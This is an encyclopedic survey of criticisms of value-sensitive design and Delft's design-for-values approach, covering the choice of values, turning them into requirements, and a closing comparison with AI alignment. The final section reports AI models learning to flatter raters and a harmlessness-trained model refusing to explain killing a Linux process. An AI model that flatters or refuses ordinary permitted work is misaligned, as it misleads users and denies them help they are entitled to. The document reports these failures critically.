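# Criticisms of value-sensitive design in the TU Delft tradition

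## How value-sensitive design came to Delft

Value-sensitive design (VSD) is a method for taking human values, such as privacy and fairness, into account throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and her colleagues have developed it since the mid-1990s, at first for computer systems. Philosophers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands adopted the method in the following decade and developed their own version, design for values, which the university's Digital Ethics Centre now applies to artificial intelligence.

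Critics object that value-sensitive design does not tell designers which values to design for, that much of a value gets lost when engineers turn it into something they can measure, and that designers who follow the method tend to overlook power. Critics who raise the last objection say a company can use the method for "ethics-washing", which means looking responsible without changing what it builds. The objections arose in roughly that order, and they are hard to understand without some idea of what Friedman proposed and what Delft did with it.

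### Friedman's method

In their 2006 chapter *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning argue that the properties of a technology make some values easier to support and others harder, so a technology is not a neutral tool that is good or bad only in how people use it. One of their examples is software that shows colleagues in different offices to one another on video. Some systems blur the picture, which protects the privacy of the person at the desk, while others keep it sharp, which lets the group see who is in and what they are doing. Whoever picks the resolution is choosing between privacy and the group's awareness of one another, perhaps without noticing.

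Designers often fail to notice the effects of their choices. In *ICT and Value Sensitive Design*, the Delft philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven (2007) retells a case about mapping software that traces how water runs downhill. The algorithm cannot compute the flow across a hollow in the ground, so it treats the hollow as filled in. Many such hollows are isolated wetlands, home to species that live in few other places, and they vanish from the maps that planners use to decide what to build where. The programmers had not foreseen this. Van den Hoven adds that some local authorities might welcome it, since environmentalists cannot protest about wetlands that are missing from the maps.

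Ibo van de Poel (2024) argues in *Design for values* that the social and ethical effects of a technology depend partly on its design and partly on how people use it. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, take what they call an "interactional stance", which holds that people shape their tools and the tools in turn shape people's lives.

In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) illustrate the method with an imaginary tax department that wants help spotting fraud. The department builds a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between its units. The inputs might include the tax a person owes, the exemptions claimed, any earlier suspicion of fraud, and personal details such as age, sex and address. The output is a yes or no on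 whether a tax return needs a closer look.

In Friedman's method, designers begin with the people involved. Direct stakeholders use the system, as do the officials here who read its output. Indirect stakeholders, here the taxpayers, rarely or never use the system but are affected by it, and they have far more to lose. Designers must also justify which groups they include and leave out.

They then carry out investigations of three kinds: conceptual, empirical and technical.

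A conceptual investigation is philosophical work in which the designers ask which values are at stake, what those values mean and how to weigh them when they conflict. One obvious value for the tax network is freedom from bias. Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum defined a biased computer system as one that discriminates both systematically and unfairly. A network that keeps flagging people who hide their income discriminates systematically but not unfairly, so it isn't biased by this definition. Data alone can't settle whether it is unfair to check the self-employed more often if mistakes are more common in their returns.

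In empirical investigations, researchers study the people who use the technology or are affected by it, with any social science method, such as interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. They could find out what taxpayers regard as fair treatment. They could also watch what officials do when the network outputs "yes", which may differ from what they say they do. Once the system is running, researchers can use the same methods to check whether the design succeeded.

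A technical investigation is about the technology itself, either an existing system or a new one built to support the chosen values. The tax department's engineers could remove ethnicity from the inputs. Umbrello and van de Poel point out that this would not be enough, because a postal code can stand in for ethnicity. If the network learns from the past decisions of experienced officials, it may also learn their prejudices. The engineers could also train the network to select cases fairly, not only to find fraud.

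Friedman and her colleagues intend these investigations to inform one another, as they did in an early project on browser cookies (the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer). The team first drew five criteria for informed consent from sources such as the ethics of medical research: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then used the criteria to judge five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer. The browsers had improved, but in 1999, as in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie without telling the user. So the team redesigned the Mozilla browser to show cookies in a sidebar as they arrived. Evaluations during that work led the team to revise its account of consent. They added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests stop reading them and agree by rote.

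Few AI projects have repeated the process like this. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied VSD to AI. Of these, 34 included conceptual work and 21 included all three kinds of investigation, but only one reported repeating any part of the process.

### What Delft added

In his 2007 paper, Van den Hoven called on ethicists to practise "front-loading ethics", doing their thinking while engineers are still deciding on a system's architecture, requirements and standards, when it can still make a difference. He thought the time was right because moral philosophy and computing had converged. Moral philosophers had moved from analysing moral language to applied problems such as war and abortion, and were starting to ask how to design just institutions. Computing had first focused on machines for their own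 sake, then developers learned from failed projects to think about users, and the field was becoming interested in social problems. From the start, his idea of design included incentives and institutional arrangements as well as software.

He also argued that if people want information technology to be just, fair and safe, somebody must be able to demonstrate that it is and compare systems on those terms. Otherwise, talk of privacy or autonomy is an empty promise. In *Values, Design and Information Technology*, van den Hoven adds the aim that people should be able to work with these systems and remain responsible human beings.

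In 2007 van den Hoven still called the approach value-sensitive design, and he described its task as building in "our accepted moral values". But people can accept values they shouldn't. In 2011 Noëmi Manders-Huits, a philosopher at Delft, argued in a critique of Friedman's VSD that a method without an ethical theory cannot separate the values people hold from the values they ought to hold.

To deal with this difficulty, Delft's design for values distinguishes social acceptance from moral acceptability. A design is socially accepted if the relevant stakeholders accept it, and morally acceptable if it respects the relevant moral values, whatever the stakeholders think. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *What is Design for Values?* sets both as goals. As an example, it says that some stakeholders may hold racist values, which should play no part in the design because nobody can justify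 them morally.

Acceptance and acceptability do not always coincide. Suppose the tax network sends far more checks to districts where many immigrants live, and officials and most taxpayers are content with this because it catches fraud. The system is then accepted without being acceptable. A fair network that taxpayers distrust would be acceptable but not accepted. Van de Poel notes that bargaining among stakeholders does not solve the problem, since a compromise may suit the powerful and still be morally wrong. He also does not want designers or their clients to decide alone. He proposes that people examine the stakeholders' values together, through collective moral deliberation.

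In their 2006 chapter, Friedman and her colleagues defined a value as whatever "a person or group of people consider important in life", with examples ranging from morning tea to clean air. By 2017 they had added the words "with a focus on ethics and morality", which brought their definition closer to the Delft one. The procedures differ more, because in the Delft version a good argument can justify overruling what the stakeholders want. The Institute's glossary defines a product as acceptable if it respects "all the relevant moral values", which leaves open how to establish which values those are.

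Delft's writers also use three terms for the route from ethics to engineering:

- A *value* is a general description of what is morally good or desirable, such as freedom from bias.
- A *norm* is a rule that says what respecting a value demands in a given setting, for instance that the tax department must not single people out because of their ethnicity.
- A *design requirement* is a condition concrete enough for engineers to build and to check, such as a ban on ethnicity and postal code as inputs.

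Van de Poel's value hierarchy, a diagram he introduced in 2013, links the three.

Umbrello and van de Poel divide value-sensitive design for AI into four phases that a team can repeat: context analysis, value identification, design, and prototyping. A single phase may need several of Friedman's investigations, which are kinds of enquiry rather than steps in a sequence.

During context analysis, the team studies where the system will operate and whom it will affect. For the tax network, that means learning how officials choose cases now, what the law allows and what taxpayers fear.

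In value identification, the team decides which values the design has to serve. Some are social goals that the system should promote, which Umbrello and van de Poel take from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Others are values that any AI system should respect, which they take from a European Union expert group's list: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The context analysis may add more. Umbrello and van de Poel insist that this phase is normative. Interviews inform it, but the team has to end with values it is prepared to defend.

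In the design phase, designers turn those values into requirements. They usually require a design to promote goals, such as finding more fraud, as far as possible without crossing the limits set by the values it must respect.

Prototyping means building the system and testing it, first on a small scale and then on a larger one, as researchers do with a new drug. A neural network can come to behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody can find by inspecting it. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore want this phase to continue for as long as an AI system is in use, with monitoring and, where needed, redesign. Van de Poel's 2024 chapter divides the process into five activities instead of four and treats conflicts between values separately.

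### The Institute and the Centre

The two Delft bodies that now promote this approach were both founded after Manders-Huits wrote in 2011. The Delft Design for Values Institute opened in March 2017, according to *Joining Design for Values Institute* (2017), which a TU Delft researcher posted on the university's weblog the same day. The institute planned to research how to put values into practice and assess them, and how values change and conflict.

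The Delft Design for Values Institute is a collaboration between five of TU Delft's eight faculties, from architecture to computer science. Its long-term aim is for every engineer, researcher and student at the university to be able to design for values and account for their choices. Van den Hoven was its first scientific director. The Delft Design for Values Institute (2022) announced van de Poel as his successor when the university extended the institute to 2027. Relations with Friedman have stayed warm, and TU Delft gave her an honorary doctorate in January 2020 (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2020).

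The TU Delft Digital Ethics Centre is younger and has a narrower subject, AI and other digital technology. TU Delft announced its launch on the university's *News & Events* page on 16 May 2022, eleven years after Manders-Huits's critique. In the announcement, TU Delft describes the Centre as van den Hoven's initiative and as a place where engineers and ethicists work together on practical questions from government agencies and companies. One partner, the Dutch employee insurance agency UWV, wanted help collecting and interpreting data responsibly. The Centre also planned to work with banks that hope to use AI to detect suspicious transactions while respecting privacy and equality. It runs a training course too.

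The question in the notice is how to prevent the next *toeslagenaffaire*, the childcare benefits scandal. Dutch authorities had wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters, and the scandal brought down the government. Umbrello and van de Poel's imaginary tax department thus resembles the real institutions around the Centre. Van den Hoven became chair of UWV's Data Ethics Committee in April 2022. According to TU Delft, in March 2023 he joined a committee that advises the Dutch tax, customs and benefits services on risk models and algorithms.

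The Centre supports this applied work with more philosophical research. TU Delft's *Delft Digital Ethics Centre* page lists three themes: the methods of design for values, moral values such as fairness and accountability, and "epistemic values", which concern what people can know from a digital system and when they should rely on it.

The TU Delft Digital Ethics Centre calls it crucial to translate ethical values into design requirements that engineers, policymakers and regulators can use. It firmly believes that this is the way to achieve responsible technology "both effectively and demonstrably". The Centre promises more than Friedman and her colleagues, whose motto is "progress, not perfection". It also renews van den Hoven's 2007 demand for proof. Before anyone can demonstrate that a tax network is free from bias, somebody must decide what counts as bias and define it in terms an auditor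 can check.

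## From 2009: which values should be designed for?

Noëmi Manders-Huits tried to bring ethics into a design team before she criticised VSD. In *Values and Pragmatic Action*, Manders-Huits and Zimmer (2009) describe how each of them tried to get engineers to design for privacy and other moral values. Neither had much success.

Michael Zimmer, an information scholar at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, worked on vehicle safety communication, a system in which cars warn one another of hazards. Each car broadcasts ten messages a second, which may include its position, its speed, the time and an identifier. Anyone who collects these messages can work out where a driver goes and when. Zimmer met the engineers, read their technical papers and circulated his findings on surveillance. Some designers answered that encryption already protected privacy, and others saw no threat at all. They rejected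 some encryption schemes that might have protected drivers better, apparently because of cost and efficiency, and working groups cancelled their scheduled privacy workshops.

Manders-Huits joined a Dutch project to build a shared infrastructure for user profiles, so that a film rental company, for example, could use an online bookshop's data about a customer. Here the ethicists had been invited. They took part in design meetings and identified where the team needed to protect privacy, but they struggled to turn their concerns into specifications that anyone could build. Then new managers took over and dropped the ethics work to get the project back on schedule.

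Earlier successes, such as Friedman's work on browser cookies, had come from university laboratories where the whole team wanted the ethics to succeed. In a commercial project, an ethicist who wants privacy to take priority over cost has to explain why it should. Manders-Huits and Zimmer list this need for justification among the main problems they could not solve, along with the ethicist's role in the team and the handling of competing goals. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from two projects described by the people who lost the argument. A better theory probably wouldn't have stopped a manager from cutting the ethics to meet a deadline. But the question of justification doesn't depend on those two projects, and Manders-Huits soon addressed it separately.

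### Five charges

Manders-Huits's article *What Values in Design?* appeared online in 2010 and in print in 2011, and is also a chapter of her Delft dissertation, *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology*. She asks whether designers can use VSD, as Friedman describes it, to build moral values into technology in a justified way. She thinks they can't yet, for five reasons.

Manders-Huits begins with the stakeholders. A firm that only wants a profitable product can stop once it has consulted enough of the obviously relevant people, but designers who aim at fairness have to find out who else the product affects, how, and how badly. This gets harder as technology gets more complex. She finds no method in VSD for finding this out, and no threshold for how much input is enough. Friedman and colleagues do suggest, as a rule of thumb, giving priority to indirect stakeholders whom the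 design affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. They admit that for some designs everyone is probably an indirect stakeholder. The rule helps a team rank the groups it has thought of, but not find those it has missed. The complaint still applies to recent work on AI. Cociancig and Heuer found that the studies they reviewed rarely explain how the researchers identified stakeholders, although structured methods for doing so now exist.

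Her next criticism concerns what designers should do with the results of empirical research. She imagines an online system for patients with an aneurysm, a bulge in a weakened blood vessel. Patients fill in a questionnaire and receive advice about their care, but they don't know how the system arrives at its advice or what other treatments they could have. What should the designers conclude if researchers ask the stakeholders about the system and a large share of them fear for their autonomy?

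According to Manders-Huits, designers may learn less than they hope from asking patients about their values. The patients may not understand the system well enough to judge it, and they may be wrong about the facts or the ethics. They may also mean different things by "autonomy". One patient might want to choose between treatments, while another might only want a doctor to be able to overrule the computer. Even people who agree on a definition can draw different rules from it, and they may change their minds after using the system.

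Manders-Huits finds the same problem in a real survey of web users that Friedman, Nissenbaum and others published in 2002, in which 67% of users worried about security and 49% about privacy. She asks whether the 67% all had the same thing in mind, and how the two figures relate. Security isn't the more important value just because more people worry about it. She wants researchers to replace surveys with deliberation, in which people state their reasons and others can challenge them.

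This criticism applies more to surveys than to VSD as a whole. Friedman and colleagues also recommend interviews in which the researcher keeps asking "why?". In their example, an elderly person doesn't mind if the family knows that visitors have come, but objects to the family knowing who they are. After a second "why?", the person explains that a new friend is none of the family's business. A designer learns far more about privacy from that answer than from a percentage. Still, asking people for their reasons doesn't test whether those reasons are good.

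Manders-Huits also says that VSD risks the naturalistic fallacy, by which she means deriving what ought to be from what is. If most aneurysm patients would rather let the system decide for them, it doesn't follow that it should. Friedman and colleagues warn against the fallacy in their 2006 chapter, but they go on to say that values depend on "the interests and desires of human beings within a cultural milieu". Manders-Huits argues that this phrase describes what a society happens to value, and that designers who take stakeholders' views as their moral guide are committing the fallacy.

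Manders-Huits also considers the concept of value itself undeveloped. Friedman and her colleague Peter Kahn define autonomy as people's ability to decide, plan and act in ways they believe will help them achieve their goals. By that definition, an aneurysm patient who picks a treatment from an incomplete list may count as autonomous, because the patient believes the choice will help. Manders-Huits finds the definition too general to guide a design.

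Manders-Huits also sees no way in VSD to tell moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". Her example is UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a city will grow over twenty years or more under different policies. Its users choose indicators that matter to them, such as the acres of farmland lost each year or the degree of poverty segregation. She admires the project but complains that the interface doesn't distinguish a demand for justice from a taste for short commutes.

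Friedman and Kahn hold that some values are universal but take different forms in different cultures. Manders-Huits challenges this with the example of human dignity. People in one culture may take dignity as a reason to treat everyone equally, while people in another may assign different dignity to men and women, or to black and white people. She asks what is left of the universal value if its content can vary that much. She calls the position "buck-passing", because the disagreement returns as soon as someone has to say what dignity requires. A list of values without a justification may also end up serving the designers' own interests.

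Her last criticism is about trade-offs between values. The designers of the aneurysm system have to consider trust, privacy, autonomy and freedom from bias (a drug company might have paid for the system to favour its product). These values can conflict. For example, to check whether the system advises all ethnic groups equally well, the hospital needs to record patients' ethnicity, which reduces their privacy. Should a majority of stakeholders decide which value comes first, or should the designers? Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat such conflicts as constraints on the design, and to hold "a good deal of discussion" where one value directly hinders another. Manders-Huits asks what would make the outcome of that discussion right, and answers that designers need an explicit ethical theory.

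### Her remedies

Manders-Huits adds four requirements to VSD and calls her improved version "Value-Conscious Design". A team has to state its moral aims, including whether it means to serve moral values or values of every kind. It has to name the ethical theory it uses. For each project it has to specify whose values count, which empirical methods it will use and how it will get from the results to decisions. And it should have something like a values advocate, a member who explains the choice of stakeholders, points out conflicts and questions design choices in light of the moral aims.

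She and Zimmer had already considered how much power this person should have. An advocate who can impose decisions may provoke confrontation, while one who only points out alternatives may have little influence. They prefer a leader who teaches the rest of the team, argues for particular choices and shares responsibility for them. Such a leader probably would not have saved the Dutch project, because new managers can remove a leader as easily as an adviser.

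### Does VSD take stakeholders at their word?

Manders-Huits says that a conflation of facts and values "is exactly what happens" when designers take moral guidance from stakeholders. Her own example, UrbanSim, counts against this as a description of VSD. Friedman and colleagues report that the UrbanSim team distinguished the values it would explicitly support from those stakeholders held. The team committed to fairness, accountability and democracy before it built the interface. It let users choose their own indicators because it was committed to democracy, so the openness that Manders-Huits criticises was a moral decision. Friedman and colleagues also describe their claim about universal values as empirical, and they list whether moral values should trump aesthetic preferences among the questions a conceptual investigation should address.

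So VSD does not require designers to treat whatever stakeholders want as justified, but it doesn't stop them from doing so. This weaker version of the charge seems right both to critics who repeat the charge and to defenders.

Jongsma and Jongepier (2020), in *Value-sensitive design and global digital health*, repeat the charge with a case from a vaccine programme in rural areas. Researchers there identified accountability, respect, autonomy, trust, sharing and access as important values. The researchers, rather than the stakeholders, then chose to concentrate on respect and accountability. Jongsma and Jongepier ask whether sharing and access are moral values at all, and they object that users of VSD identify and define values without justifying them. Designers can therefore go wrong by deferring to stakeholders or by following their own preferences, because neither gives them a reason they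 could offer to someone who disagreed. The same case shows why designers still need stakeholders. Local organisations pointed out that "I don't know", one of the answers on a required form, had a very negative connotation in the local language, which no ethical theory would have revealed.

As a planning tool, UrbanSim could also show people the consequences of each policy and leave the choice to politics, which many systems can't do. The designers of the aneurysm system, for example, have to decide which treatments it recommends, so they can't avoid ranking values that way.

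### Which values, or which theory?

Manders-Huits asks designers to name an ethical theory but doesn't name one herself. The choice of theory could change how the aneurysm system is designed. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on well-being, might want it to steer patients towards the treatment with the best results, while a Kantian might object to steering people who don't know their alternatives. If designers can't say which values to serve, they may be no better at saying which theory to follow, in which case Manders-Huits's complaint about buck-passing also applies to her own proposal. The review *Ethics and Values in Design* (2021) rates the normative orientation of her paper with Zimmer as "weak". Friedman has a related reason for not committing VSD to a theory. According to Cociancig and Heuer, she and David Hendry wrote in 2019 that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement".

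Naming a theory lets people see and dispute the assumptions behind a decision. If a hospital says that it ranks treatments by expected years of healthy life, for example, patients can challenge that criterion. But stating the criterion doesn't prove that the ranking is right.

Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, accept most of Manders-Huits's diagnosis and try to narrow the choice. They recommend a mid-level ethical theory, which gives a team a handful of principles for one field. They argue that general theories such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics are too abstract to settle particular cases, and that comparison with earlier cases isn't enough on its own because people need some principle to judge which similarities matter. The best-known example of a mid-level theory comes from medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress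 use respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice.

Jacobs and Huldtgren expect people with different general theories to agree on such principles. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both support respect for autonomy in medical research, for different reasons. The team then makes the principle specific by spelling out who must do what, when and how. For the aneurysm system, "respect autonomy" might become "show each patient every medically accepted treatment before recommending one". The theory should also be simple enough for non-ethicists to use.

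If the general theories do converge, it matters less which of them a designer holds, and this is the best answer to the worry about buck-passing. But people can agree on a list of principles and still disagree about their weight. A utilitarian and a Kantian may both respect autonomy, yet disagree when respecting it leads patients to choose worse treatments. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the criticism that people balance principles differently and that it is unclear how to justify one balance over another. They also leave the choice among mid-level theories to practitioners. In *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020), Jacobs later chose to build on the capability approach, a theory about what people are actually able to do and be.

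Few designers of AI have followed this advice. Of the 37 studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, only two derived their values from an explicit ethical theory, one of rational autonomy and the other of meaningful human control. Cociancig and Heuer judge that the only practical effect of adopting a theory is to replace Friedman's list of values with another list, in order of priority. This effect is more significant than it sounds, because the lack of such an order was one of Manders-Huits's complaints.

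Friedman's group has defended the openness of VSD on other grounds. In *Value sensitive design as a formative framework*, Hendry, Friedman and Ballard (2021) distinguish frameworks that prescribe steps from "formative" ones, which guide designers within bounds. Under VSD, for instance, designers must address the interests of both direct and indirect stakeholders but may choose how. Hendry and his co-authors compare VSD to a compass, and warn that overly specific instructions may not fit the situation and could lead to designs that do more harm than good. This is a sensible defence of flexible procedures, but it doesn't answer Manders-Huits, who could accept any number of procedures as long as designers justified the values they ended up with. The paper doesn't directly discuss whether VSD needs an ethical theory.

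Manders-Huits's central point has become the accepted view at Delft. By 2025 philosophers there, including van den Hoven, were writing that designers must justify stakeholders' values independently, probably with the help of ethical theory, because acceptance doesn't establish acceptability. Like her, they favour mid-level theories, such as John Rawls's theory of justice and Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which he defines as nobody having unchecked power over you. A designer can use such a theory both to defend a value and to work out what it demands, which fills much of the gap in her proposal. But a designer with a theory of justice and a theory of freedom still can't determine from them how much of one value to give up for the other.

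### Four ways to handle a conflict

Delft's philosophers offer designers four strategies for handling conflicts between values: maximise, satisfice, respecify and innovate. The conflict between privacy and freedom from bias in the aneurysm system shows how the strategies differ.

To maximise, the designers score each possible design on both values and choose the one with the best overall score. This works only if they have some way to compare a loss of privacy with a reduction in bias.

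To satisfice, designers set a minimum for each value and accept a design that meets both. They might require that the system's error rates differ by no more than two percentage points between ethnic groups, and that only three named auditors can see a patient's ethnicity. Designers don't have to put the two values on a single scale, but someone has to justify those limits. If no design meets both minimums, the designers must lower one or give up.

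Respecifying means looking for another reasonable interpretation of what a value requires. Suppose the team had translated privacy into "do not record ethnicity". If the rule was meant to stop staff from using the information against patients, the team could instead store ethnicity separately, use it only to test for bias and delete it afterwards, so that the two requirements no longer conflict.

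*Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (Kozlovski 2022) discusses van de Poel's example of biofuels, which reduce greenhouse gas emissions but can raise food prices by competing for crops. Van de Poel changes the requirement from "no competition" with food production to "minimize competition", which allows newer biofuels that compete less. This removes the conflict between the stated requirements, but people may still pay more for food.

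Innovation means finding a new option that satisfies the original requirements. The hospital could test its system on synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that don't describe any real patient. If this works, nobody has to rank privacy against freedom from bias. But the records must reproduce the relevant patterns among real patients, and critics doubt that synthetic data fully protects privacy.

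The strategies partly answer Manders-Huits's criticism about trade-offs. They give designers alternatives to voting or following their own preferences, and a successful innovation can make the trade-off unnecessary. When it doesn't, the strategies don't give designers reasons for the weights they assign, the minimums they set or the new interpretation they adopt.

Kozlovski doubts that an ethical theory could always decide between conflicting values, because some values have no common unit of measurement. One nuclear reactor may be more secure and another more sustainable, yet neither may be better overall, nor the two equally good. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Kozlovski calls such options "on a par". Decision-makers then have no further reason to prefer either option, and they may choose by committing themselves to one. A society might choose the more sustainable reactor, for example,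 because it wants to be a green society. They can do this only among options that are already acceptable, so they can't use it to excuse a bad design.

On this view, Manders-Huits asks for too much if she expects a theory to rank every pair of values. Designers would still need a theory to show that both options were acceptable, and they would need to decide who should make the commitment. Kozlovski suggests that the people affected by the choice should generally make it. This is fairly easy to arrange for an aneurysm patient weighing a risky operation against years of uncertainty, because the system can present both options and let the patient choose. Recording ethnicity is harder, because each patient who refuses makes it more difficult to detect bias against the others.

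## From 2013: turning values into requirements, and the comparison with AI alignment

Suppose a hospital has decided which values its software should serve and can justify the choice. If privacy is one of those values, its engineers still can't build it until someone tells them what to store, what to hide and from whom.

Van de Poel's value hierarchy, from *Translating values into design requirements* (2013), runs from values at the top through norms to requirements at the bottom. In his 2024 chapter, Van de Poel explains that designers can move through it in either direction. Going down, they ask what a value requires in a particular setting, which he calls specification. Going up, they ask what purpose a requirement serves, which can reveal unstated values. In architecture, for example, the value of beauty might lead to the norm that a building should follow the classical tradition, and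 that norm might lead to requirements for its columns.

A norm is one reasonable reading of a value, and a requirement is one reasonable way to satisfy a norm. An architect can usually trace columns back to beauty, but beauty doesn't require columns, since many beautiful buildings have none. Each step from value to requirement is therefore a judgement that somebody has to defend, and a team can make every step in good faith and still lose most of what it cared about.

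### A requirement that misses its value

Suppose the hospital wants to share patient records with outside researchers. The value at stake is privacy, from which philosophers have drawn several norms, including limiting the risk of personal harm, preventing biased decisions and protecting people's freedom to choose. The team picks limiting the risk of harm and decides the main danger is someone recognising a patient in the data.

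It then adopts a requirement called k-anonymity. Every record must share its identifying attributes with at least k − 1 others, and the team sets k at 3. The engineers delete the names and replace exact ages and postcodes with ranges, until each patient looks like at least two others:

| Group | Age | Postcode | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40–49 | 2600–2699 | male | epilepsy |
| A | 40–49 | 2600–2699 | male | epilepsy |
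| A | 40–49 | 2600–2699 | male | epilepsy |
| B | 50–59 | 2600–2699 | female | asthma |
| B | 50–59 | 2600–2699 | female | diabetes |
| B | 50–59 | 2600–2699 | female | epilepsy |

Both groups have three members, so the table meets the requirement. Anyone who tries to match a known patient to a row has at most a one in three chance of choosing correctly. But a neighbour who knows that a 44-year-old man from postcode 2628 is in the table can learn that he has epilepsy without knowing which row is his, because all three men in group A have it.

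Raising k to 10 would not help if all ten patients had the same diagnosis, and the wider ranges would make the data less useful for research. The team could add a rule that every group must contain at least two diagnoses. But if one of the three men had asthma instead, the neighbour who guessed epilepsy would still be right two times out of three, and an employer might act on those odds.

The team chose a norm, a kind of harm, a list of attributes that count as identifying, and the number three, which does not follow from the idea of privacy. Auditors can check the requirement quickly and will agree on the result, but they are measuring only group sizes. Asking the upward question, what k = 3 is for, would have exposed the mistake. If the team wants k = 3 so that nobody can learn a patient's illness and use it against him, group A fails.

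In a similar real case, an AI system that estimated how ill people were gave black patients lower risk scores, even when they were sicker, because race correlated with healthcare spending in its data. These patients received lower reimbursements as a result.

Fairness is especially prone to this problem because it has many rival statistical measures. In 2025 philosophers at Delft, van den Hoven among them, warned that optimising for the wrong one can do lasting harm to vulnerable groups. For example, a bank's fairness measure might require it to approve loans at the same rate in two districts. If the bank gets a hundred applications from each district and approves fifty from each, it meets the measure perfectly. But suppose 46 borrowers repay in the richer district and only 30 in the poorer one. The twenty in the poorer district who don't repay then have a bad credit record and will find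 it harder to borrow again.

Designers still have reason to use measures. Van den Hoven's old complaint about empty promises applies here, since a hospital that promised "privacy" without specifying a requirement would be harder to hold to account than one that promised k = 3.

### Delft's replies

Delft's philosophers don't deny that values get lost in these steps, but they have tried to improve them. Their first recommendation is that designers work on the concept before specifying it. A 2018 post on Delft Design for Values says the 2013 paper undervalued this work. Some philosophers now call this work conceptual engineering, which means deliberately revising a concept to serve its purpose better.

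Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy, and whether the hospital's table protects privacy depends on which one is used. If privacy is secrecy, the table fails because of group A, though a better rule might fix it. If privacy is control over one's own information, no value of k is enough, because nobody asked the patients. The hospital would need a database that records what each patient agreed to share, and a way for patients to change their minds. If privacy is what Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, it depends on whether information flows where people find it appropriate. Patients might accept researchers seeing the table but object to an employer seeing it. So the team had chosen a conception of privacy, perhaps without noticing, before it wrote any norms.

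Designers can't always find the right conception of a value in advance. People felt that Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, invaded their privacy even when it wasn't recording. A designer who thought of privacy only as control over data would have missed this.

The Delft method already includes monitoring, which is meant to catch such cases. Uber learned in 2014 that its pricing algorithm, which raises fares when demand rises, also raises them when people are trying to flee an attack, making it easier for the rich to escape. The company eventually set up a control room where a person can switch the algorithm off in an emergency, although the operators were slow to respond at first. The Delft philosophers recognise that monitoring has an obvious weakness. If the bank keeps checking only its approval rates, it will keep concluding that it is fair, whether or not it is.

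Values themselves can also change after a design is finished. Van de Poel lists five ways in which this happens:

- A new value may emerge in society, as sustainability did in the later twentieth century.
- An existing value may turn out to matter for a technology to which it had seemed irrelevant.
- People may come to give one value more weight against another.
- The best conception of a value may change, as with Google Glass.
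- A new technology may call for a new specification. Safety demands different things of a plastic ship than of a steel one.

Designers can prepare for this by making systems easy to adapt, though that works better for some systems than for others. Uber could change its pricing, but the hospital can't recall a table it has already given away.

In these replies, Van de Poel concedes that there are currently no good methods for checking whether a design embeds the values its designers intended. The lack of such methods is hard to reconcile with the Digital Ethics Centre's promise to achieve responsible technology "demonstrably". He also prefers "design for privacy" to "privacy-by-design", because design will never resolve every privacy problem.

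### Systems that learn

Checking is harder still when the system learns. In 2020 van de Poel proposed an account of when an AI system embodies a value, rather than its designers merely intending it. He holds that an artefact embodies a value if it was designed for that value and if, because of that design, using it properly serves the value. A sea dike embodies safety, but a badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, even if its designers had good intentions. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing because nobody designed it for that.

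Van de Poel extends this account to whole systems, which normally consist of artefacts, people and institutions. AI adds artificial agents and what he calls "technical norms", the coded rules that govern those agents. Because an artificial agent adapts to its surroundings, it may stop serving a value that its designers successfully built in, which he calls "disembodying" the value. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* he attributes the difficulty of controlling AI to this capacity for learning. In 2020 he recommended monitoring and redesigning such systems, keeping people in charge, and considering whether to make some of the coded rules unchangeable.

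Another strand of Delft work, on meaningful human control, concerns what it takes to be in charge of a system. A person behind the wheel of a self-driving car does not control it if they have no time to intervene. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment ("tracking"). It must also be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation ("tracing"). By this standard, a system can be under human control without anyone operating it directly, and having someone watch it does not guarantee control.

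Researchers in technical AI alignment, who try to make trained AI systems behave as intended and to check that they do, face the same problem but start from the system's behaviour rather than from the values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, divides aligning AI with human values into a technical part, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values it would be right to encode. Design for values has concentrated on the normative part and on turning values into requirements.

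### Values written down and values learned

For several years the main technical method for AI alignment was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers from a language model. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at Anthropic proposed that the answers should be helpful, harmless and honest.

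In a critique of this method, *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) objects that developers left the three words largely undefined. Two of the seven researchers behind the paper work at Delft. In an influential 2022 project, developers let the paid raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Raters may guess what a Western employer wants to hear. In one experiment, raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical. They also tend to reward agreement, which teaches models to flatter. The three aims can conflict. For example, a model trained to be harmless may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program.

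The value hierarchy fits the complaint made by Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, though they don't use it. The developers had three values at the top and thousands of ratings at the bottom, with no written norms in between. The raters supplied the norms one comparison at a time, and nobody could read or dispute them.

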